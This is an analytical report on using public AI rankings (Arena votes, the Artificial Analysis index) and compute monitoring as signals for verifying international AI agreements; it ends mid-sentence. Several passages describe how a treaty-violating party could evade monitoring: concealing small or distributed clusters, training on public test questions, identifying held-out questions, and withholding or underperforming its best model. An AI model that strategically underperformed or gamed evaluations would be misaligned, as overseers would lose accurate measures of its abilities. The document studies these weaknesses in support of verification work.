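# Public AI capability rankings as monitoring signals for international AI agreements

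## What an AI agreement has to watch, and why public rankings are considered

An international AI agreement is a commitment between states to limit, pace or report the development of advanced AI. No agreement with binding limits on what AI systems may be able to do exists, though researchers have drafted several. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and to open a channel for AI incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes these steps as confidence-building measures, the voluntary kind that Cold War rivals used to become more transparent to each other, and notes that they have no means of enforcement or verification. In November the two presidents also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement contained the point, according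 to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump has also declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation".

According to Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, American and Chinese developers do not currently provide the information that even the modest incident channel would need, and no US federal law specifically obliges AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Anyone tracking how fast the frontier (the most capable models in existence, released or not) is advancing therefore has to work largely from outside the companies.

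### What the proposals would restrict or report

Most draft agreements regulate the size of training runs, the computing power that a site or party may operate, or the dangerous capabilities of finished models. A training run fits a model's parameters to data, and its size is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set a limit in FLOP. The four, all from 2025, are Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path*, Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, and a draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues for a coalition led by the United States and China.

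The last two columns below are calculations added to those limits. They show how long a cluster of Nvidia H100 chips would take to reach the banned level if each chip sustained about a third of its peak of roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second.

| Proposal | Training run banned above | Licence or monitoring from | 10,000 H100s reach the ban in | 1,000 H100s reach the ban in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 3 to 4 days | 5 weeks |
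| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | no figure | 5 weeks | 50 weeks |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | about 10 years | about 100 years |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | about 10 years | about 100 years |

The choice of threshold determines what an inspector has to find. Under the strictest one, running a thousand chips for five weeks would be a violation. The two loosest proposals also cap processing speed. Miotti and colleagues set the cap at 10¹⁹ operations per second, about the combined peak of 10,000 H100s, and Aguirre sets it at ten times that.

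As an example of a rule about capabilities, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes one that would require developers to test future frontier models for how much they would widen access to weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unmanageable result before releasing the model at scale. Such a goal must be turned into concrete, checkable claims before anyone can verify it, and *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats this step as a task in itself. "Fewer than 10²⁵ operations" is already a checkable claim, but "no dangerous capability" becomes one only when the parties have agreed on a test, a score and a procedure.

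### A signal is less than verification

The literature uses "verification" broadly. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, defines it as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, include activities that other writers call reporting or monitoring. That breadth suits a survey of methods, but for rankings it blurs the important difference between verification and these other activities.

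A monitoring signal is any observation that changes how likely it is that a monitored party (a state bound by the agreement, or a developer under its jurisdiction) has done something the agreement covers. Verification establishes, to a standard the parties accept, whether the party kept its commitment. Fresh cooling towers on a satellite image are a signal. If inspectors then enter the building, count the chips, repeat part of the logged work and get the logged result, that is verification, or a large part of it. Bayes' rule gives the strength of a signal:

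odds of a violation afterwards = odds before × (probability of the observation if there is a violation ÷ its probability if there is none)

Suppose a treaty body puts the chance of a forbidden project at 5%, then makes an observation that is four times as likely under a violation as under compliance. The odds move from 1:19 to 4:19, and the chance rises to about 17%. That is a good reason to ask for an inspection, but not to accuse anyone. An observation that is equally likely in both cases would leave the chance at 5%.

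### Why most proposals watch compute

The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists five properties that make computing power, or compute, a strong source of signals and a workable target for verification.

Compute is necessary because frontier models need enormous amounts of it. According to the Board, the compute used to train them doubled about every six months for a decade. It is physical and therefore detectable, because large runs occupy large clusters in data centres. It is excludable because a state can withhold chips, whereas data and algorithms can be copied freely. It is quantifiable in operations per second, memory and connections between devices. Its supply is also concentrated, with a single company, TSMC, manufacturing about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten find the same concentration in the rest of the supply chain, since three firms produce high-bandwidth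 memory and only ASML makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. With so few suppliers, they argue, states could in the worst case halt production altogether.

The usual methods follow from these properties.

- Chip tracking follows each AI chip from the factory to a registered data centre.
- On-site inspectors count chips, look for tampering and install cameras.
- Satellite and aerial images, together with electricity records, help to find undeclared sites.
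- Security features inside the chips log or attest to what the chips have computed.
- Separate devices attached to the chips intercept network traffic or measure power use.
- Partial re-running repeats a sample of a declared workload in a data centre that both sides trust.
- Advance notice obliges a developer to report a large run beforehand, and the compute provider to check the report before granting access.
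- Whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence draw on the people involved.

Much of this is still only proposed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that the vast majority of the approaches they surveyed needed years of research, though physical inspections could begin immediately and often substitute for missing technology. The UN Scientific Advisory Board collected expert estimates of what it would take to build verification into hardware, which range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

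Another weakness is that training compute is only a proxy for what models can do, which is what states mostly care about. The plain-language *Summary* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, calls this proxy "useful, though imperfect". Even if a state could prove that a rival's training run stayed below the compute limit, it might still not know whether the resulting model was dangerous.

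### How compute could become a weaker signal

Compute can fail as a signal because it becomes harder to observe, or because it becomes a poorer guide to the resulting models even when it is visible. Four developments contribute to one or both problems.

**Better algorithms.** Researchers keep finding ways to reach a given capability with fewer operations. If the compute required halves every *h* years, a capability that takes *C* operations today will fall to a limit of *L* operations after *h* × log₂(*C*/*L*) years. The strictest and loosest limits in the table, 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations, differ by a factor of 1,000, or about ten halvings. At one halving a year, a capability that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take 10²⁴ in about ten years. At two halvings a year, this would take about five years. These rates are illustrative. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the pace open, while Harack and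 colleagues assume it may be rapid so that their schemes would still work if it is. A limit therefore has to fall over time to keep covering the same danger. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes one critic, Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

Distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can bring the small model close to the larger one's abilities with far fewer operations, possibly without crossing any compute threshold. The saving varies with the two models and the task, so a treaty cannot specify a single rate. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model for a narrower purpose, raises a similar problem because it typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Scher and colleagues propose a separate,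 lower limit of 10²³ FLOP on work done after the main run. This would close part of the gap in principle, but monitors would have to detect much smaller activity.

Scher and Thiergart warn that several clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run, and that a ban on large runs would itself push cheats towards this method. How much efficiency they would lose by spreading training over many sites is uncertain. Harack and colleagues assume the loss would be very small, which is a deliberately pessimistic premise.

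Small sites are hard to detect. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chiller plants that look odd on a building of its size. A facility with 1,000 has air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. The satellite-image classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. This is one open-source study with only four small sites, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the figures also assume that nobody is hiding anything. With active concealment, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, and they estimate that roughly a million chips worldwide have no traceable owner.

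Thresholds count the operations used in training, but a developer can also use more compute when the model answers, by letting it reason at length or by sampling many answers and keeping the best. Suppose a model solves a problem in 10% of attempts, the attempts are independent, and a correct solution is easy to recognise. Twenty attempts then succeed with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, with no change in training compute. How much a real model gains depends on how well it, or its user, can pick out the right answer, so there is no general rate for converting one kind of compute into the other.

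Compute is still worth monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten expect chip tracking and the supervision of known chips to hold up fairly well as thresholds fall, and they expect the search for hidden sites to fail first. Even under all their pessimistic assumptions, Harack and colleagues think that a few years of serious work could make rules on data-centre computation verifiable. A treaty body would sensibly want to supplement compute monitoring with a second source of evidence whose errors have different causes.

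### Watching outputs instead

The obvious thing to monitor is the models' behaviour. Ideally the parties would test each other's systems under agreed conditions. Scher and Thiergart treat this as a separate verification goal and identify three difficulties: making sure that the model under test is the real one, protecting both sides' secrets, and having tests that measure the right thing. According to Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, outside evaluators today generally get only "black box" access, meaning they can put questions to a model and read its answers but can't see its training data or inner parameters. MIRI judges that in 2026 capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. Taylor (2026), who set up the US government's centre for AI testing and now runs an AI company, calls this widening gap "verification asymmetry" in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*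 and wants public, standardised testing tools to close it.

Public rankings already exist and need no treaty, inspectors or government consent, so they are a unilateral technique, like satellite images. Baker and colleagues propose a verification scheme built from six layers of hardware and personnel checks. Rankings would fit best among the scheme's "less robust" supplements, which include open-source information.

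The two rankings that matter most here are Arena and the Artificial Analysis index. Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena, shows users two anonymous answers to the same prompt and asks them to vote for the better one. It turns the votes into a rating for each model, much as chess federations rate players. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs them through a fixed set of tests and averages each model's results into a single number.

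Comparisons of this kind already matter politically. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that democracies can slow down only as far as their companies' lead over China's allows, and such a policy requires measuring that lead. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that China's best models score about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier, although the United States has roughly 16 times the computing power. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian doubts that such numbers drive decisions at all. She observes that Washington still fears China is about to win, even though Chinese models have trailed in test after test.

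A treaty body that uses a third party's ranking to monitor developers is relying on results for models that those developers chose to supply. In terms of the odds formula, what it can learn depends on how differently compliant and non-compliant developers would appear in the ranking. If both would get the same score, the ranking gives no evidence of a violation, even if it is an excellent guide for customers.

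Using a public ranking to monitor an agreement involves four tasks. The first is to interpret the scores, which means knowing what a gap of a given size implies and how much of it is noise. The second is to correct for inflation, because a developer who knows the test can prepare for it, and may have entered many versions of a model and published only the best. The third is to allow for hidden capability, since a state or company that is breaking an agreement has strong reason to withhold its best model or show it at less than full strength. The fourth is to decide whether a corrected score serves only as a tip-off, directing closer inspection, or as a trigger, a value that obliges a party or body to act.

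## How to read a score built from users' votes

### From one battle to a published score

Suppose someone asks Arena to repair a spreadsheet formula. The platform picks two models, at least one of which is already open to the public, and shows their answers side by side. New and leading models come up more often, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. The user can continue the conversation before voting that the left answer is better, the right answer is better, the two are tied, or both are bad. Arena reveals the models' names only after the vote.

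Arena excludes some votes from its ranking and describes these filters in its *Leaderboard Changelog*, which has recorded changes in method since July 2025. It caps the number of votes it keeps on very common prompts, which removes around 10% of all votes, and drops conversations in which the user tried to make a model reveal its identity. Since September 2025 it has also discarded votes from people whose voting looks statistically abnormal.

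Arena then fits a score to every model at once with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns wins and losses into ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Sb − Sa)/400))

Sa and Sb are the two models' scores. Fitting means finding the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) mentions that Arena has also used the running Elo update from chess. Unlike Bradley-Terry scores, Elo scores depend on the order of the battles.

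Because the formula uses only the difference between two scores, adding 200 points to every model's score would not change any prediction. Arena therefore sets the scale by fixing one model's score. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) identifies that model as Mixtral 8x7B, an older open-weight model (anyone can download its parameters), fixed at 1,114 points. A score of 1,500 is meaningful only when compared with another model's score on the same ranking and the same day.

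Arena lists a model once its rating has settled, which takes at least 1,000 votes. If the votes came in before the model's public release, Arena marks the score "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. Since 30 July 2026, Arena has also offered a faster method called AutoEval, which ranks models using reward models built on past users' preferences, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*. Arena advertises results within hours instead of days. An AutoEval score predicts how people would vote, so analysts should record it separately from scores based on actual votes.

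### What a lead means, and how much of it is noise

For a lead of 10 points, the exponent is −10/400, and 10^(−0.025) is about 0.944. The win rate is then 1/1.944, or 51.4%. The table gives the same calculation for larger leads. Its last column shows roughly how many votes each of the two models needs before a lead of that size is statistically distinguishable from zero at the usual 95% confidence level.

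| Lead in points | Expected win rate of the leader | Votes needed per model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% | about 9,300 |
| 50 | 57.1% | about 370 |
| 100 | 64.0% | about 90 |

A model that trails another by 100 points still wins more than a third of the time, and when the gap is 10 points, users prefer the two almost equally often.

The margin of error follows from the formula. Take a model that has played *n* battles against opponents of about its own strength, whose scores are already well known. Its observed win rate *p* has a standard error of √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*), which is 0.5/√*n* near an even win rate. Turning the Bradley-Terry formula round gives the lead as 400 × log₁₀(*p*/(1−*p*)). Near *p* = 0.5 this rises by 400/(2.303 × 0.25), or about 695 points per unit of *p*, which is 7 points for each percentage point of win rate. Multiplying the two gives

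standard error of the score ≈ 695 × 0.5/√*n* ≈ 347/√*n* points

The standard error of a model's score is about 11 points at 1,000 votes, 6 at 3,000 and 3.5 at 10,000. A 95% interval extends about twice that far in each direction, or about 22 points for a newly listed model with 1,000 votes. If the errors in two such models' scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, or about 16 points. A 10-point lead between them is therefore smaller than its standard error.

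The rule tends to understate the error in a score. Lopsided battles carry less information, and at a win rate of 91% the standard error is about 604/√*n*. Several votes from one person are also not independent. Arena publishes an interval with each score, and analysts who have it should use it instead. The rule is for the many cases in which a press release or news story gives only a score and perhaps a vote count.

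### What the formula takes for granted

The Bradley-Terry model gives each system a single score, so its predictions are always transitive. If A leads B by 50 points and B leads C by 50, A must lead C by 100, and the model predicts that A will beat C 64% of the time. But real systems have strengths in different fields. One may win on fiction and lose on code, and there can even be cycles in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The fit averages out these contradictions, so they don't show in the published scores, but comparing predicted with actual results for individual pairs reveals them.

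The comparisons also have to form a connected network. If no chain of comparisons linked two groups of models, the votes could not determine the gap between the groups. This matters for a long series because Arena retires old models. Voters have probably never compared a 2023 model directly with a 2026 model, so the gap between them is a sum of links through models whose time on Arena overlapped. If five links have independent standard errors of 6 points each, the standard error of the sum is about 13 points. Random error of that size is tolerable, but errors in the same direction at every link would add in full.

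The votes have to be an unbiased sample of whatever the score is supposed to describe. Arena reweights its head-to-head comparisons to offset how often each model appears, and says its scores stay unbiased whatever sampling it uses. That may well be true for the choice of pairs, but reweighting cannot correct for who votes, what they ask, or a developer that tries several private variants and releases the best.

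### Why a rank is a worse signal than a score

If one model truly leads another by 5 points and each has 3,000 votes, the standard error of the gap is about 9 points, so the weaker model will appear ahead roughly 29% of the time. A list of ranks would show the two models as first and second whether the lead was 5 points or 80.

A model's rank can also change when the model itself has not. If two rivals release better models, the top model drops to third. In July 2025 Arena changed how it weights battles, which widened its intervals and produced more tied ranks. A useful record for monitoring consists of the score, its interval, the number of votes, the date and the name of the ranking.

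Huang and colleagues, at MIT and IBM, tested how few votes need to be removed to change which model ranks first. They estimated how much each vote affected the score gap between neighbouring models, deleted the most influential votes, and recalculated all the scores to confirm the result. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, deleting two made two versions of GPT-4 swap first and second place. Both votes were upsets, in which one of the GPT-4 versions had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, suggested in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* that the user may have mis-clicked or not been paying attention.

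Upsets have this effect because a vote changes a score in proportion to the difference between the result and the prediction. Losing a battle it had a 95% chance of winning lowers a model's score almost twice as much as losing an even one, but for a model with 5,000 votes the drop is still only around 0.1 to 0.2 points. Deleting two votes can therefore only reverse a lead of well under one point, which nobody should have treated as a lead. The two votes also have to be chosen for their effect, since deleting two at random would almost never matter. Allowing for the intervals doesn't fully solve the problem. Huang and colleagues found rankings in which one model was alone in first place even with the intervals taken into account, but lost that position after they deleted a small fraction of the votes.

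The ranking on MT-bench, a set of 80 questions designed to separate models on skills such as mathematics, reasoning and writing, was much more robust. Huang and colleagues had to delete 92 of 3,355 human judgements, or 2.7%, to change the leader. They cautiously attribute this to the carefully built questions and expert annotators. They also show that rankings flip more easily when scores are close, so it is at least as plausible that GPT-4 simply had a wide lead over the runner-up, Claude-v1, among the six models compared. The same pattern appears in basketball, where deleting 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed the top team.

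### What a vote measures

A vote records which of two answers one person preferred, on a prompt of their own. Votes do carry information about quality. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper in which the platform's founders presented it, found that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters.

The mix of prompts limits what the votes can detect. When Arena sorted its prompts by difficulty in November 2025, it classed only 5.5% as expert-level. A new model that equaled its rival on ordinary prompts but won 70% of the expert ones would lead by 147 points on the expert prompts. Its overall win rate would be 0.945 × 50% + 0.055 × 70%, or 51.1%, which is a lead of about 8 points. A large gain in the abilities that matter for an agreement could therefore be indistinguishable from noise in the overall score. Arena's separate Expert ranking would show the gain,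 but with larger errors, since 10,000 total votes would include only about 550 on expert prompts, giving a standard error of 15 points.

User preference also correlated only weakly with accuracy when Arena used automated search agents to check more than 2 million factual claims from its own battles in July 2026. The agents found about 87% of the claims in the text ranking accurate. Arena now offers an optional ranking that gives accuracy a weight of 25%, and most of the models that users like best lose points as that weight rises.

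### Style, length and Arena's correction

Long, neatly formatted answers tend to win. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, describes the platform's correction, which adds each answer's length and its number of headers, bold passages and lists to the Bradley-Terry fit. The fit then estimates how much of a win is associated with each feature and credits only the remainder to the model. The length feature is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, so 20 words against 40 counts for far more than 500 against 520. Length was the dominant feature. With the correction applied, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most frontier models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone.

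The best recent evidence comes from compar:IA, an arena that the French government runs on the same principle. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 French votes, controlling for the other features measured and for which model wrote each answer. An increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, in length with 8%, and in variety of vocabulary with 17%. These equal about 18, 14 and 27 points on the Arena scale, each larger than the standard error of a newly listed model's score. The association with bold text nearly vanished in conversations of several turns.

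When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted the ranking for everything they measured, 36 of 116 models moved by ten places or more. Adjusting for formatting alone moved Mistral's Large model from 3rd to 24th. They found no evidence that the adjusted ranking was more accurate. They compared the original and formatting-adjusted rankings with seven sets of test results that don't depend on votes, including the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. The formatting-adjusted ranking agreed slightly less well with all seven, though each difference could have been due to chance.

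Good models may also write clearer, more complete answers, in which case a correction for length removes some of the quality along with the padding. Observational data cannot separate the two. Li and colleagues also acknowledge this limit, and Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both raw and corrected scores. An analyst can treat the gap between a model's two scores as a rough extra margin of error. Arena may also treat style differently across its rankings. In August 2025 it made uncorrected scores the default on its search ranking because style affected votes differently there.

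### How the measuring instrument changes

A treaty body would want to follow one measurement for years, but Arena's voters, prompts and formulas all change, each with different consequences.

The voters have become harder to please. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. "Both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% of the total over the whole period, and their share for the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share also rose within the same voters, so changes in who voted cannot explain all of the increase. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner showed no trend. This is reassuring for Arena scores, which rest on comparisons, but a multi-year series of approval or complaint rates could show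 decline while models stood still or improved.

On 12 May 2026, Arena began counting votes from direct chats, in which a user talks to one model. Since March it had been turning 10% of these chats into battles between two randomly drawn models. The new votes come from longer and harder prompts, with more coding and instruction-following. They also brought two new biases: users favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. Arena added a term for each bias to the statistical fit that produces the scores, as it had done for style.

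More votes narrow the intervals, but the mix of prompts also changed, and that alone moves scores. If a model wins 60% of coding battles and 50% of others, raising the share of coding from 20% to 30% lifts its overall win rate from 52% to 53% and its score by about 7 points, with no change in the model. Arena also planned to add the March-to-May votes gradually over the following month, so the break has no single date, and a score recorded in April may no longer match what Arena now computes for the same period.

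**Agent Arena, June 2026.** On 4 June Arena launched a ranking for models that work as agents, carrying out tasks of many steps with tools such as a command line or a web browser. It has no pairs and no votes between two answers. Arena assigns each session a model at random and initially measured five things:

- whether the user finally pressed the approve or disapprove button for a task
- whether praise outnumbered complaints in the user's messages
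- whether the agent fixed a mistake after a correction (steerability)
- how many further commands it needed after an error on the command line (bash recovery)
- whether it tried to use a tool that does not exist

For each signal, Arena estimates how much better sessions go with a given model than with a baseline, normally an even mix of the available models, and averages the results into a "net improvement". Random assignment makes this a fair comparison at any one time, and the tasks are closer than chat to what worries governments. Net improvement has a serious defect as a long-term series, because the baseline improves as the available models do. An unchanged model's net improvement will fall, and the leader's could stay flat for years while the frontier advanced steadily. Arena also gives recent sessions more weight so that the ranking reflects current strengths. Net improvement cannot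 be compared directly with Arena scores, which use a different unit and a fixed reference.

Arena changed its definitions in September and October 2026. The old steerability signal only counted what happened after a user's correction. An agent that needed two corrections and fixed one mistake would score 50%, while an agent that needed 40 and fixed 30 would score 75%. Since 30 September Arena has judged every turn it can, so getting things right the first time counts. This is a better measure, but Arena observed that the newest frontier models need fewer corrections and that the old score missed this advantage. The change should therefore widen their lead immediately, and anyone who plots the old and new values on one line may mistake it for faster progress.

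On 12 October Arena replaced bash recovery with "bash reliability". The old signal ignored sessions without errors, while the new one counts failures per command. Arena reported that many models shifted. A language model now decides whether a command failed, instead of a simple set of rules, so switching to another judge later could move the series even if the definition stayed the same. Arena has found that language model judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. The bias may be much smaller here, because whether a command failed is a narrower question than which answer is better. On 18 November Arena announced a further update to the signals, along with a new Agent Arena Index.

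Smaller changes can also mislead. In July 2026, Arena recalculated the scores of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, on four rankings using only votes from 1 July onwards, so the scores listed under that name before and after the change were based on different sets of votes.

A monitoring body can account for changes in a ranking's method by keeping its own dated copies of the scores and comparing models that have not changed. If thirty models with unaltered weights move by a median of 12 points when the method changes, the method caused that shift. Open-weight models suit this best because a developer cannot quietly replace them. Chen and colleagues tested a related idea on their own data. When they adjusted for monthly shifts estimated from other models, the average rise in "both are bad" votes fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

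A bridge of this kind fails when a new method treats frontier models differently from older ones, as the steerability change probably does. The remedy is to recompute the old data under the new definition. Arena has promised to publish recomputed scores for both redefined signals in its public datasets. Those datasets need checking because they can differ from the website. In *Text style control is out of sync*, the user andreferretti reported that one dataset lacked a model the website showed in the top ten, and Arena's staff then updated the file by hand. Outsiders can also refit the vote-based scores themselves with the ranking code Arena publishes, but only on the fraction of votes it releases.

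## How to read a score built from a set of tests

A composite index averages several tests into a single number. That number depends on which tests its makers choose, and they keep revising that choice. Unlike a ranking based on votes, it isn't affected by changes in voters' tastes. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is the most useful example for monitoring because its makers publish the weights, the test conditions and a history of the changes.

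### From nine tests to one number

Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself instead of collecting results from developers. It reaches each model through an API, the interface through which outside programs send prompts and receive answers. Under its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, every model gets plain instructions without worked examples. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, may write as much as their developer allows, and other models may write up to 16,384 tokens (word fragments). Artificial Analysis retries failed requests up to 30 times, then reviews by hand any question that failed every time. Some providers block certain questions, which can lower a score, though Artificial Analysis considers the effect immaterial.

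Version 5.0.1, in use since November 2026, combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories. Developers cannot see the questions, or at least the answers, of the held-out tests.

| Category | Test | What the model has to do | Tasks | Runs | Weight | Held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Office projects that span several weeks | 91 | 1 | 15% | yes |
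| | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business software | 657 | 1 | 5% | yes |
| | GDP.pdf | Questions on long professional documents | 100 | 5 | 5% | no |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 132 | 3 | 15% | yes |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks at a command line | 66 | 3 | 10% | no |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Research workflows at a command line | 70 | 3 | 15% | no |
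| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics problems | 40 | 5 | 10% | yes |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Factual questions | 3,000 | 1 | 15% | yes |
| | HLE-Diamond | Expert-level exam questions | 1,000 | 1 | 10% | no |

Most of the tests produce a percentage, which Artificial Analysis averages over the runs. For AA-Briefcase, language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judge the work, partly by comparing two models' submissions, and the results become a chess-like rating. Artificial Analysis converts that rating to a fraction between 0 and 1 with the formula (rating − 500) / 2000. A lead of 100 rating points therefore adds 5 percentage points on this test and 0.75 points on the whole index. Such ratings change whenever new models enter, so Artificial Analysis freezes each model's rating on the day it joins the index.

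Mistral Large 4, a model from the French company Mistral, shows how the total comes about. Raschka (2026), who maintains a gallery of model designs, calculated its category scores on version 5.0 as 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general ability:

0.25 × 40.6 + 0.25 × 18.9 + 0.25 × 13.0 + 0.25 × 31.7 = 26.05

The official total is 26.0. Raschka warns against relying on this sum because the AA-Briefcase rating on a model's page can change after Artificial Analysis has frozen the rating it uses in the total. He also notes that some model pages show an estimate while the independent test is pending. An analyst should record whether a score is an estimate or an independent test result.

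A test's scoring rule matters as much as its weight. On AutomationBench-AA, a model gets partial credit for each objective it completes, but nothing for a task in which it breaks a rule. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 68.5% this way, according to Artificial Analysis, but fully completes only 41.6% of the tasks. If the purpose of an agreement depends on whether an AI system can finish a job without help, the full-completion rate is the relevant figure, and the index does not include it.

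### How large a gap has to be

In January 2026, Artificial Analysis estimated the index's 95% confidence interval at less than one point either way, based on more than ten repeats with certain models, according to VentureBeat. That interval covers only how much a model's score varies when it takes the same tests again, not how much the score would vary if the test makers had written different tasks.

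The size of this second error depends on the number of tasks, *n*. The 0.5/√*n* rule for Arena win rates gives a standard error of at most 6 percentage points for the 70 tasks of Terminal-Bench-Science, or 0.9 index points after multiplying by the test's 15% weight. Doing the same for the other tests except AA-Briefcase, then adding the squares and taking the root, gives a combined standard error of at most about 1.5 points. Part of this error cancels when two models take identical tasks, but a two-point lead on the index is still weak evidence that one model would also beat the other on a fresh set of similar tasks.

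Graders are another source of error. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the language models that grade three of the tests and updated a fourth test. Most scores moved by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points even though the model had not changed. Scores also depend on how long a model may reason. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* lists a model separately at each level of reasoning effort, and in November 2026 two settings of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 held the first two places. Two developers' best scores are comparable only if both models ran at their highest setting.

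### Why the tests keep changing

A test is saturated when the best models answer nearly every question correctly. A better model can't score much higher, so scores no longer show which model is better. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that tests tend to saturate within one to three years of release. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, for this reason. Its January 2026 overhaul removed three saturated tests at once, and the top score fell from 73 to 50, according to VentureBeat.

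Changes to the index have become frequent. It went through nine versions, counting small corrections, between January and November 2026, four of them in September. The blogger datamager, who rebuilt the index's history from archived pages, noticed that the top score was 69 in August 2025 and 61 about a year later, although the frontier had moved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6.

datamager also tried to forecast when the top models would reach 90% on each test. Terminal-Bench 2.1 would last until about October 2026, the physics test CritPt and the long-document test AA-LCR until early 2027, and the customer-service test 𝜏³-Banking and the coding test SciCode beyond 2028. By the end of October 2026 Artificial Analysis had removed or replaced all five. Saturation is therefore only one of the reasons for a change, and a monitoring body can't predict from test scores alone when its series will break.

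Another reason is that developers can download public questions and train their models on them, which raises the score without an equal rise in ability. Artificial Analysis has responded by giving more weight to held-out tests. Version 4.2, launched in September 2026, gave them 40% of the weight, double their share in version 4.1, which Artificial Analysis (2026) said reduces labs' ability to game the evaluations. Their share rose to 45% in version 4.3 and is 60% in version 5.0.1.

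If a developer raised its score on every public test by 10 percentage points by training on the questions, its index score would rise by 8 points on version 4.1, where public tests have 80% of the weight, and by 4 points on version 5.0.1. Even a 4-point rise is larger than the gap between many neighbouring models.

"Held out" also covers different degrees of secrecy. Artificial Analysis counted only the solutions to the original CritPt test as held out. It tests proprietary models through an API, so even the questions of a fully private test reach the developer's servers. To exploit them, the developer would have to spot them among ordinary traffic and work out the answers, which is much harder than downloading a public file. But a company or state that expected an index score to have consequences under an agreement might consider it worth the effort.

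### Linking one version to the next

Scores from different versions are not directly comparable. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 points on version 4.1.1 and 53 on version 4.3, and Mistral Large 4 scored 38 on version 4.3.2 and 26 on version 5.0, though neither model had become worse. If a treaty had set a limit of, say, 60 points in August 2026, the most capable models would have been back under it in September because of the version change.

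Statistical offices have a similar problem when they change the basket of goods behind a price index. They price both baskets for the same period and use the ratio of the two results to carry the old series forward. For AI rankings, a group of models scored on both versions serves the same purpose as the shared period.

Six models fit that description for the step from version 4.1 to version 4.3. The old scores of Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra come from a July overview by Artificial Analysis (2026), and Claude Opus 5's comes from the August update. Those of GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 come from Willison (2026), a blogger who follows the index. The new scores come from the announcement of version 4.3. Some of the old scores predate the August change of graders, which adds an error of up to one point for most models.

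The ratio of the averages is 44/57, or 0.772. Multiplying each old score by 0.772 gives the ratio link. The straight-line link also lets the spread between models change, and the best fit is

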